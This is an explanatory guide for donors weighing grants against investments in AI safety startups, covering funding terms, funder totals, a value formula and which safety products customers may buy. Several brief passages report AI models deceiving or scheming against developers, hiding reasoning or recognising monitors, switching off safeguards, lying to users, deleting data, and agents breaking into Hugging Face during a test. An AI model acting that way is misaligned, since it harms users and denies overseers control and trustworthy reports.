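# Investing in AI safety startups or giving them grants: how a safety-concerned donor can choose

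## How safety startups are funded, and the terms used

AI safety startups are young charities or companies that try to reduce the risks of advanced AI. A donor can give them money or, if the startup is a company, buy part of it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has received both gifts and investment. It started in June 2023 with a gift of $1,535,480, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a for-profit company and had raised money from investors.

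### Grants

A grant is money given for a charitable purpose, with no repayment or ownership in return. Usually the applicant sends a plan and a budget to a grantmaker, who looks into both the plan and the people and decides where a donor's money goes. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the grantmaker can leave the money unrestricted, pay for only part of the organisation's work, or promise more if the grantee reaches certain milestones. Apollo's first grant was for startup costs. Its next grant from the same funder was for general support, which normally means that the organisation can spend the money as it thinks best. That grant was $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support*.

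Grant funders tend to base the size of a grant on the project's budget. Manifund (2025), a nonprofit funding platform, complained in notes for a talk that funders pay what the work costs rather than what it is worth. An investor instead pays according to what the company might one day be worth, which can be far more than this year's salaries and computing bills.

In the United States, donors can usually deduct gifts to a registered charity from their taxable income. Many new projects have no charity of their own, so they work under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money and handles the administration. Apollo had a fiscal sponsor until it changed its legal form.

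### Shares, rounds and SAFEs

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone who holds 1% of the shares has a claim on roughly 1% of what the owners receive, and often a vote. A charity has no owners, so it has no shares for an investor to buy.

Startups rarely pay dividends, so shareholders mostly have to wait for an exit to turn their shares into cash. An exit happens when another company buys the startup or when the startup lists on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO). Until then, the shares are illiquid, meaning they are hard to sell, even if they are worth a lot on paper. Plenty of startups never reach an exit, and their shares end up worthless.

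Companies raise money in funding rounds, in which a group of investors invests at around the same time, often with one lead investor who negotiates the terms. The early rounds are called pre-seed and seed, and later ones are named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). Apollo Research's was a seed round led by the investment firm 50Y. The company described it as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than it was raising.

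The names of investment rounds can mislead, because grantmakers use them too. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in AI safety, launched a call for founders named Project Tailwind. It offers "pre-seed" funding starting at $200,000 and "scale" funding starting at $20 million, which can exceed $200 million. If a donor hears that a project has raised a seed round, they can ask whether anyone received shares in return.

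Very young companies are hard to price, so many early investors put off setting a price by using a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity. The investor provides cash now, and the company issues shares at a later funding round, usually with a cap on the price the investor pays per share. Unlike a loan, a SAFE has no due date and pays no interest.

Suppose a donor puts $100,000 into a SAFE with a post-money cap of $10 million. "Post-money" here means that the cap already includes the money the company has raised on SAFEs, so the donor can work out the stake by simple division:

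100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1%

A year later new investors value the company at $40 million and add $10 million of their own in exchange for new shares. The SAFE converts to about 1% of the company just before their money arrives. The new investors then own a fifth of the enlarged company ($10 million out of $50 million), and everybody else's portion shrinks by a fifth. The donor is left with:

1% × (1 − 0.20) = 0.8%

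This shrinking is called dilution. The smaller stake can still be worth more, since 0.8% of a $50 million company is $400,000 on paper, four times what the donor put in. Each new round dilutes the stake again. A second round that sold another fifth of the company would reduce it to 0.64%, and setting aside new shares for employees would reduce it further.

The cap only limits the price at which the SAFE converts. If the new investors had valued the company at $5 million, below the cap, the SAFE would have converted at their lower price, into about 2% of the company before their money came in. If no later round happens, the donor may hold the SAFE for years. If the company closes, creditors are paid first, and there may be little left for the donor.

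### Funds, accounts and company forms

Some donors buy shares or SAFEs directly with their own money, and are usually called angel investors. Others invest through a venture fund, which pools money from many people and institutions, buys stakes in a number of startups, and pays out the proceeds over about ten years. The fund's managers, or general partners, pick the companies. The limited partners supply most of the money but don't choose the investments, so a donor who joins as a limited partner is relying mainly on the managers' judgment. Limited partners can't lose more than they agreed to put in. Managers commonly charge around 2% of the fund a year and keep around 20% of the profit.

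Despite its name, a donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. The donor contributes cash or shares, normally takes the tax deduction straight away, and later recommends where the money should go. The sponsor legally owns the money and makes the final decision. Manifund is a sponsor of this kind as well as a funding platform. Some sponsors also let an account invest in private companies. Any proceeds go back into the account, where the donor can use them only for charity.

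Apollo is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where many American startups register, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They don't have to put the public benefit ahead of profit, and a PBC can sell shares and pay profits to its owners.

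An organisation that becomes a company can still receive grants. Apollo Research expects philanthropy to keep funding part of its governance work and research. Funders differ on whether they will support for-profits. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, notes that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, can fund them in some cases. It also reports that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants since 2017, cited friction over grants to for-profits as one reason for closing it in August 2026.

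### How much money there is

Grant funding is easier to estimate than investment. The table lists the larger funders from Manifund's digest as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Coefficient's own plans |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | A guess, from $130M or more in grants that the foundation was finalising in June |
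| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30M | $100M | An upper limit, which also covers causes other than AI |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | No figure | $100M | A plan in a job advertisement; Astralis had mobilised over $60M by August |
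| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mostly published recommendations; some rounds are still to come, and not all the money is for AI |

The OpenAI Foundation's entry is the least certain, because by 1 November the foundation still hadn't published a list of the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entry is among the most certain because its recommendations are public, although the fund had already revised them down once.

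With the smaller funders included, the digest's figures add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some dollars twice, because funders give to one another, and the 2025 total leaves out Astralis. Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. The broader $409 million figure for 2025 comes from adding up two of its public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more widely. Those lists are also incomplete. Manifund found no record in them of the $160 million that Coefficient gave in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Funding is clearly rising, as Coefficient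 committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Investment is much harder to estimate. Manifund's talk notes from 2025 put spending on AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year and spending on safety in the hundreds of millions, a ratio of between 100 and 1,000 to one. But these figures cover all spending rather than venture capital alone, so they give little indication of how much investors put into safety companies or into AI assurance, the trade in products and services that test, monitor, secure, audit or insure AI systems.

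Total funding for AI safety startups is hard to estimate, partly because companies often don't disclose how much they raised in a round (Apollo named ten investors but gave no amount). It is also unclear which companies to count. A firm that sells security software for AI agents might be a safety startup or an ordinary cybersecurity company with new marketing, and including such firms could change the total a great deal.

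Halcyon Futures offers nonprofits up to $3 million in seed grants and companies up to $5 million in venture investment, "and sometimes much more", according to Manifund. Coefficient Giving expects its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. By default, the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, under an arrangement the foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient says it is doing this because it funds work on AI policy and doesn't want a financial interest in companies that the policy would affect.

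### Why the choice matters more now

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017. All philanthropic funding for the field through mid-2026 probably totaled less than $5 billion. Much larger sums may follow, because AI companies' employees and early investors hold shares that they have promised to donate or may decide to donate.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the main example. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Those pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, if Forbes is right about how much each of them owns. That same month, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. The company itself has pledged 5% of its shares, according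 to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Early investors are in a similar position. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's giving, invested in Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the stake at an estimated $500 million in November 2025. By then, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy.

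The most widely quoted forecast, from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, is that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings will create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimates that this would provide around $40 billion a year if the owners spend a tenth of it annually. That money would be spread across all causes, but if only 5% went to AI safety, it would come to $2 billion a year, more than everything in Manifund's digest for 2026.

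None of this money is certain to arrive, because share prices can fall and donors can change their minds or take decades to give. The Next Web also notes that the money comes from the same few companies, whether through founders, employees or corporate budgets. A crash in AI valuations could shrink grant budgets just when safety startups found it hardest to raise investment.

For a donor deciding today, the forecast mostly affects when to give. Transformer describes a post in which Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued that a dollar given before the wave is worth more than one given after it. Coefficient Giving makes a similar argument, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. Shares may pay out too late for a donor to give early. In the discussion of *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*,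 an Anthropic investor who was asked about taking profits out called illiquidity "a big constraint to my philanthropy". The investor also conceded that investing in startups to redistribute the gains works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon.

Coefficient's grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that staff time, rather than money, often limits their giving, and other large funders said the same. A donor who can find and judge a project that the big funders haven't got round to may therefore make more difference than the amount of money would suggest, whether they make a grant or buy shares.

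Supporters of investing argue that customers will pay for much safety work, so companies can do it at a scale that charities would struggle to reach. They add that the donor may get the money back and be able to use it again. Supporters of grants argue that much of the most important safety work is a public good with no paying customer, so it will happen only if someone funds it with grants.

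## Setting a grant and an investment side by side

A startup can be a good choice for a grant but a poor one for an investment, or the other way round. To compare the two, a donor needs a common unit, such as the good a dollar would do in the best grant they could make outside this startup. That grant is worth 1 per dollar by definition, so an option worth 1.2 does 20% more good for the same money.

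### The formula and its two tests

The comparison needs four estimates:

- a is the share of the money that is additional. It is 0 if the startup would have raised the same amount from someone else.
- b is the good that each additional dollar does, measured against the alternative grant.
- M is the average multiple that an investment returns, counting the failures. If nine startups return nothing and a tenth returns 15 times the money, M is 1.5.
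- r is what a returned dollar is worth today, allowing for delay, fees and the chance that the donor never gives it away.

With g for a grant and i for an investment, a dollar given to the startup is worth:

a_g × b_g

A dollar invested in it is worth:

a_i × b_i + M × r

The a_i × b_i term is the good the investment does through the startup, as with a grant. The M × r term is the value of the money that comes back. It doesn't include a_i, because an investor collects the return whether or not the startup needed their money.

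Whoever invests a dollar gives up the alternative grant, which was worth 1. So investing makes sense only if:

a_i × b_i + M × r > 1

A gift to the same startup is the better choice if:

a_g × b_g > a_i × b_i + M × r

The gift also has to be worth more than 1, or the money should go to the alternative grant.

Donors can also buy ordinary shares and donate the proceeds later, which Founders Pledge's *Impact investing report* (2018) calls investing to give. Here a_i is close to 0, so the value is about M × r. If a donor thinks an index fund would score 1.1, a startup has to score more than that. A startup with a lower score might pass the first test only because the donor thinks giving later is generally better.

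The bar of 1 also applies only to money already set aside for charity, for example in a donor-advised fund. The bar is higher for an investment made from taxed income, because the usual deduction for gifts doesn't cover investments. In *Don't default to nonprofit*, a post for Manifund, Carol N and Austin (2026) calculate that at a 37% tax rate, a deduction lets a donor give 59% more for the same sacrifice. A deductible gift of the investment's proceeds would later recover some of that difference.

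### Why b can differ, or be negative

A grant might pay for research that the startup publishes openly, while an investment in the same team might pay for a sales department, so b_g and b_i need separate estimates. Either can be larger, because sales may do little for safety, or they may put a useful safety tool into hundreds of companies that would never have read the research.

Either can also be negative. A startup that automates research may speed up AI development more than it helps safety, and one that tests models may give AI developers an undeserved reputation for caution. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a founder from Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, describes hearing both criticisms. The founder also describes getting opposite verdicts on the same startup, sometimes from the same person a month apart.

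The replies to that post were just as divided. One commenter thought almost all startups were good for the world, apart from a small set that speed up AI. Another wrote that the typical startup idea someone thinks is net positive is in fact net negative, then withdrew most of this and limited the criticism to companies building general-purpose frontier AI. Because people who follow the field disagree this much, a donor should be wary of any estimate of b that comes only from the founders.

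When b is negative, additional money does more harm, so a high value of a makes things worse. The investment could still pass the first test if M were large enough, but the donor would be funding harm now in the hope of funding good work later. Because the harm would come first and the returns might never come, a donor can reasonably rule out such companies before doing any arithmetic.

### A hypothetical startup

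All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | a_i | b_i | M | r | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| Other investors are keener | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Other investors are keener because returns look better | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| The company does harm | 0.3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

In the starting case, the startup does 1.5 times as much good per additional dollar as the alternative grant, but only 30% of the donor's money is additional. The additional money is therefore worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The expected return adds 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, for a total of 1.05, so the investment just passes.

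Small changes in the estimates would reverse the answer. With the other numbers fixed, the investment comes out ahead only if a_i is above about 0.27, and few donors could tell 0.27 from 0.3. Cutting r from 0.4 to 0.3 would also put the grant ahead, by lowering the result to 0.90. A result this close to 1 is mainly useful for deciding which estimate to work on next.

The third case reflects a trade-off that Founders Pledge describes. An investor who insists on market returns often just displaces another investor who wanted the same deal, so a high M tends to come with a low a_i. The company in the third case has better prospects than the one in the starting case, but investing in it is a worse use of the donor's money.

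Suppose the startup in the starting case would also accept a gift, and a_g is 0.8 because few other people are offering one. If b_g is 1.5, the gift is worth 1.2. That is more than either the investment or the alternative grant, even though the donor gets none of the money back.

### Two common errors

An investment is free only if M × r is at least 1, so the chance of getting the money back isn't enough to make it free. In the starting case M × r is 0.6, so each dollar invested gives up 40 cents' worth of the alternative grant. With r at 0.4, investments would have to return 2.5 times the money on average to be free. Investing also feels easier than giving, and Wong and Roderick worry in *EA-aligned impact investing* that this will draw people away from donations that would have done more good.

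A donor can also undercount the returns. In the comments on *Donating is mostly better than impact investing*, a forum version of the Founders Pledge report, one reader agreed with the conclusion but couldn't find a comparison between the problem of crowded deals and the benefit of getting the money back. The complaint is fair, because returns make up more than half of the investment's value in the starting case.

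The other common error is to credit the investor with everything the company does. Leaving a_i out of the starting case gives 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, double the correct answer. Dividing credit by ownership, so that someone who supplies half of a round claims half of the results, can also give a badly wrong answer, even though it looks more careful.

Jonathan Harris, founder of the Total Portfolio Project, a research group for altruistic investors, worked through an example of this with illustrative numbers. He was discussing the Global Innovation Fund, which backs early-stage projects in poorer countries. In his example, the fund supplies $1 million of a project's $2 million first round. The project has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, later funders put in $14 million and it produces 14 million units of good. One unit is the good a dollar does at a top charity recommended by the evaluator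 GiveWell. Counting by share credits the fund with half of the expected 1.4 million units, or 0.7 units per dollar.

Harris then takes off what would have happened anyway:

1. The later funders would have done 1.4 million units of good with their money elsewhere, which leaves 12.6 million.
2. There is a 21% chance that another organisation would have solved the same problem, which leaves about 10 million.
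3. The 10% chance of success brings this down to about 1 million.
4. Other funders might have filled some of the gap in the first round, so Harris credits the fund with 30% of that million instead of half.

The result is about 300,000 units, or 0.3 per dollar, less than half the first answer. Here, b is 0.5 (a million units from a $2 million round) and a is 0.6.

The adjustment can also go the other way. If the other funders would join only when this one leads, Harris would credit its $1 million with the whole round, and a would be 2. The investors' shares don't have to add up to 100%. If a round needs both of two investors to go ahead, each can correctly conclude that it depends on them. In *A Framework for Investing with Altruism*, Harris (2021) treats an investor's impact as a tool for making decisions that each investor has to assess independently, not as a fixed quantity to be divided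 among them.

### Can one company be best at both?

Even with careful estimates, a donor may doubt that one company can be very good at both making money and reducing risk. Ben Stewart, who works at Longview Philanthropy but was giving his own views, made this argument in a reply to Carol N and Austin.

A few companies make most of the profits, and a few projects may do a large share of the good. Stewart thinks that reaching the top in either usually takes an obsession, and that nobody can put two separate obsessions first. The choices that make the most money will often differ from those that do the most good, because profit depends on who can pay and how much, and the people who most need help often can't pay. For example, a company that monitors AI systems might earn the most by catching rude chatbots at banks, even if the greatest need is to catch deception in the most advanced models.

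So Stewart expects most successful organisations to do well at one aim and be mediocre at the other. He cares more about having companies with good impact and mediocre profits than the reverse, but thinks they might have done just as well as nonprofits. He says much the same problem applies to impact investing, so a donor who wants both impact and returns may do better to look for them separately. Founders Pledge makes a similar point about companies having to solve two hard problems at once.

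Austin accepted that profit and impact diverge at the extremes, and wouldn't send more philanthropic money to Nvidia or SpaceX. But he argued that a founder who sells a company has money and experience to put into the next generation of startups, while the head of a successful charity still has to persuade grantmakers. He also wants large funders to pay for good results once they have been achieved, with earlier funders holding shares in the organisations that produce them. That would tie profit more closely to impact and weaken Stewart's argument, but it's only a proposal, and the return on an investment made today depends on what customers and buyers will pay.

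Stewart wasn't convinced that companies are better at rewarding the right people. He also expects the coming wave of donations to let nonprofits raise money faster and grow larger, which would remove some of the reasons to start a company.

Another reply to Stewart is that an investment only needs a total above 1 in the formula, so it doesn't have to be outstanding on either part. The hypothetical startup scores 0.45 on direct good and 0.60 on returns. Either score would be poor alone, but their total of 1.05 narrowly beats the alternative grant. Stewart's argument is therefore a good reason to expect few startups to pass, and to distrust a pitch that promises exceptional results on both. It doesn't rule out a company that is fairly good at both, and Stewart himself allows for exceptions.

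### How published frameworks differ

In a 2018 report, Founders Pledge separates the good a company does (b) from the difference an investor makes to it (a). It lists circumstances in which investing might suit a donor, rather than combining a and b with the returns in a formula. The problem should be important and neglected by other investors, and the donor should be investing in young private companies, willing to accept a financial sacrifice, and better informed than other investors. Founders Pledge says its overall views haven't changed since the report.

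The Total Portfolio Project's framework is closer to the formula here. It adds up an investment's financial return, its impact return and any strategic return, such as useful contacts, and recommends investing if the total is above zero. Giving the money away now loses 100% financially and gains 100% in impact, so it scores zero. The financial return is what the investment earns beyond a fair market return for its risk. If a dollar invested at market rates and given later does as much good as a dollar given now, this return equals M × r − 1. The impact return is a_i × b_i. Leaving strategic returns aside, the test becomes:

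a_i × b_i + M × r − 1 > 0

This is the first test again, with the 1 moved to the other side.

Wong and Roderick describe how the project applied its framework to Mind Ease, an anti-anxiety app. Leading the funding round with $500,000 would save an estimated 3,000 years of healthy life. Saving as many through the best charities would cost $150,000, so the impact return was 30%. The project assumed that the investment would earn a fair market return, so the total return was also about 30%, and the investor went ahead.

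The result depended heavily on the assumption about returns, which sets M × r to 1 in the formula here, for a total of 1.3. With the hypothetical startup's 0.6, the total would be 0.9 and the investment would fall short. The estimate of direct good was also uncertain. One researcher put the benefit per user at 0.25 years of healthy life and another at 0.01. The project used 0.02, close to the lower figure.

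Work on mission-correlated investing adds a complication, because M and r may rise and fall together. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a startup returns three times the money if progress is fast and nothing if it's slow. Suppose too that a returned dollar is worth 0.6 if progress is fast, because the need is greater, and 0.2 if it's slow. The averages are still 1.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.6, but the returns are really worth:

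(3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.9

If a dollar were instead worth 0.2 when progress is fast, perhaps because an AI boom had made many other donors rich, the returns would be worth only 0.3. The direct good would still be 0.45, so the hypothetical startup's total would be 0.75 rather than 1.35.

*Mission-correlated investing* therefore recommends holding more of the investments that pay off when a donated dollar does the most good, even if the companies make the world worse. One example is buying shares in AI companies as a hedge against powerful AI arriving soon. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* suggests eventually putting 5–20% of an altruistic portfolio, adjusted for risk, into such investments. But the model assumes that investing does no direct good or harm, which amounts to setting a_i × b_i to zero. It can therefore help a donor value the returns from a safety startup,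 but not the startup's work.

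## Deciding whether customers can pay for the work

An investment's average multiple, M, depends on whether anyone will buy what the startup makes. It's worth finding this out early, because a project without customers usually needs a grant.

### Five questions about the customer

1. Who would buy it? The founders should be able to name a kind of organisation and the person there who controls the budget, such as the head of security at a bank that uses AI agents to write code.
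2. What does the buyer lose without it? Leaked passwords, deleted data and fines all cost the buyer money. A slightly lower chance of a global catastrophe is worth a lot to the world, but hardly any of that benefit goes to the customer who paid for it.
3. Can others use the result without paying? Anyone can read a published paper. Apollo Research announced in 2024 that it was adopting Inspect, a free framework for testing models, so a startup selling a rival framework would have to beat a price of zero.
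4. Is the market large enough for investors? Suppose ten AI developers each pay $3 million a year for outside testing, and one startup wins half the business. It has $15 million in annual sales, and at ten times sales it's worth $150 million. That is a good small company, but venture investors count on a few companies worth billions to make up for all the failures.
5. Would a better product for the buyer also reduce severe risks? A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files might one day stop a more capable agent from switching off its own safeguards. A tool that makes a chatbot match a company's brand probably won't.

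If the startup has only a few customers, it may survive for years without its shares ever becoming worth much. If its product sells well but does nothing to reduce severe risks, b_i is close to 0 and the donor is only investing to give.

### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

*The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026) makes the most complete argument that customers will pay. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, published it alongside Apollo's announcement that it was becoming a company. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, including projects that would take an expert six months or longer.

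He wants a product to speed up safety work more than AI development in general, or to make advanced agents safer to use. He also wants a clear reason to expect the product to help with AGI-level systems. The work customers ask for should improve the safety of the most advanced models rather than pull staff away from those models. The product also has to make a profit.

Hobbhahn thinks five fields could meet these requirements:

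- evaluations, meaning tools that automate tests of what models can do and tend to do
- monitoring and control of AI agents
- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model
- red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures
- computer security, both for AI developers and for firms that use AI.

He prefers companies partly because of the cost of computing. He expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks venture investors can usually supply that much faster than philanthropists can. He also argues that companies and governments dominate most fields and nonprofits rarely do, so he wants people who care about extreme risks to run the leading safety companies. Founders who care only about profit might eventually build the same products, but he fears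 they would wait for failures first.

Hobbhahn thinks theory, including agent foundations (the mathematical study of how agents reason and pursue goals), should stay in nonprofits. He thinks the same of most governance research, although consultancies might sell some advice. Other services could make a small profit but never grow enough to interest investors, and he suggests running those as nonprofits, small consultancies or loss-making parts of larger organisations.

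A reader who was considering building monitors himself objected that if monitors make AI more reliable, firms may use more of it. He suggested asking whether an AI company that cared about safety only as far as it made money would build the same product. The person replying for Apollo agreed that monitors could make commercial AI more useful, but argued that they were unlikely to advance the most capable models. The reader still worried that more useful products would make developing new models more profitable. That effect is probably small for one startup, but it grows with the startup's sales, so a donor shouldn't count every new customer as a gain for safety.

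### Whether today's work will transfer

Hobbhahn's argument depends on transfer, the degree to which safety work that sells today also helps with more capable future systems. He calls the assumption that this work will transfer "load-bearing" and says people who reject it shouldn't be convinced by his argument.

Transfer holds only if future systems resemble current ones. Hobbhahn expects the first systems that automate research to be transformers, the design behind today's language models. He expects developers to train them on large amounts of data and then by trial and error on longer and longer tasks. The assumption would still hold if systems gained better memory or the ability to keep learning, unless that changed the basic design or training method.

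Even then, some tools would transfer to a new model design better than others. Security work depends mostly on what a system can access and who is using it, so a new design may make little difference. Testing tools would need some changes, and interpretability methods might carry over only in part. For monitoring, Hobbhahn thinks a model's written reasoning could become unreadable, but the code it writes and its other interactions with software should stay readable for longer.

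Customers' problems also have to overlap with severe safety problems. Many firms want to stop models leaking private data, but far fewer need to know whether a model inside an AI company is scheming against its developers. Hobbhahn accepts that these problems are mostly separate but sees two kinds of overlap. A method such as a well-calibrated monitor may work on both once it is built. An ordinary fix can also help directly. For example, access controls that keep out human intruders also restrict a misaligned model.

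People who think AI safety mainly needs more theory have good reason to reject all this. If nobody understands how a very capable agent's goals form, practice at catching today's clumsy failures may teach little about an agent that can anticipate the checks. Hobbhahn himself says his arguments are less clear for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Events in 2026 gave the doubters some support. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research later wrote that tests on finished models could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Hobbhahn told the US Senate in September that tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, on the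 lack of good ways to oversee many agents working together. He had used AI agents to analyse the records and found that their work was often wrong or overconfident.

Transfer is still possible. Apollo responded by asking for access earlier in training, where its staff could use much of what they already knew. But a testing product from 2024 could have lost much of its value in two years, even if the team's skills hadn't. A donor can ask the founders which parts of their product would still work if a model hid its reasoning, recognised the monitor or cooperated with hundreds of copies of itself. If they can't name any, the donor should use a low b_i.

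### Who pays for each kind of work

AI developers are the main buyers of evaluations and red-teaming for the most advanced models. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or by subsidising their use of its models, and that some decline. It doesn't give the amounts. Apollo Research reports in *From Research to Product* that it ran a pilot with Anthropic to attack the system that decides which actions Anthropic's coding agents may take, then a similar pilot with OpenAI in September 2026. Apollo published no price for either, and pilots don't show that a customer will keep buying. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that there are no common technical standards. The shortage should help a good startup charge more, but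 the lack of standards makes it harder to prove the quality of its work.

Monitoring has many more potential buyers, because any firm that uses agents can suffer from their mistakes. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes coding agents that lie to users, delete data and introduce security holes, and points out that people can't check hundreds of agents by hand. What firms would pay for monitoring is less clear. Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve* offers the company's monitor for free and asks teams that want to host it themselves to get in touch, so a donor can't treat sign-ups as evidence that people will pay. Startups also face competition from large firms. Bratton's *‘Guardian’ Apps Aim to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports that the business software company ServiceNow and several startups are building AI to watch over other agents.

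For interpretability, the clearest customers are again AI developers. Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, agreed in November 2026 to place researchers at OpenAI to study models during training. OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but neither company has announced a fee. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A takeover at that price could make investors rich, but it wouldn't show that many customers want the product.

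Security may be the easiest work to sell, since developers and ordinary firms already have budgets for it. Hobbhahn's example is Irregular, which works on both evaluations and computer security. OpenAI lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the outside work it has cleared for publication, but again doesn't say what it paid.

Insurers have reason to want good tests because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Hobbhahn's example is the AI Underwriting Company, which writes standards and offers insurance for AI risks, although he gives no sales figures. Firms that use AI would pay the premiums. But an insurer only needs to worry about losses its policies cover, and no policy could pay out after human extinction.

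Governments pay for some research that has no customers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the UK's Alignment Project funds work on keeping AI systems under control, with backing from several governments, companies, venture investors and philanthropists. Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into alignment research, according to the same report. A donor should assume that only governments and other donors will pay for most of the theory and governance work on Hobbhahn's list of exclusions.

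### How a list from 2023 turned out

Many of these ideas existed before there was much of a market for them. In 2023, Eric Ho, who later co-founded Goodfire, listed about a dozen in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*. The table shows five of his ideas and some companies that now do similar work, though some of their founders may not have read his list.

| Idea | Buyers Ho had in mind | Companies doing similar work |
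|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | AI developers and firms that use their models | Gray Swan |
| Evaluations and audits | AI developers and firms that use their models | Irregular, AI Underwriting Company |
| Monitoring | Firms that use language models | Apollo, ServiceNow |
| Interpretability software | Researchers, and firms that must explain what their models do | Goodfire |
| Data labelling by experts | AI developers | Mercor |

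Ho correctly predicted companies in all five areas, but their existence is weak evidence of how much they reduce severe risks. Mercor, for example, finds experts to help train AI models, which may improve the models' abilities more than their safety. Ho also expected most of what firms monitored to be mundane. Hobbhahn replied in 2023 that an evaluations company would find few customers building the riskiest models and far more using ordinary ones.

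Ho guessed that risk and compliance would take a mid to high single-digit percentage of AI spending. Hobbhahn makes a similar comparison with IT security, which he puts at about 5–10% of the IT market. If firms spent $400 billion a year on AI, 5–10% would be $20–40 billion. Both men are reasoning by analogy, and Hobbhahn says the true share could be much lower or higher. Even if they're right, most of the money would go toward everyday faults, so the whole figure would overstate the market for work on severe risks.

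### Laws and pledges that create customers

A law can create customers for a product by making it costly to go without it. Illinois has gone furthest in the United States, requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect a year earlier, and it was still on schedule at the end of November 2026 (FOX 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*).

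Only a few companies will need audits, since the law applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, which isn't the same as testing whether its models are safe. A large accounting firm could win the contract and hire a few safety specialists to help. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated in June that the field had about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. A startup that plans to rely on these audits for income needs enough money to last until 2028.

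Demand is weaker elsewhere. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors, which could help buyers find an auditor but wouldn't oblige anyone to hire one. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, but developers can do much of this themselves. The Act's code of practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators as well, with some exceptions.

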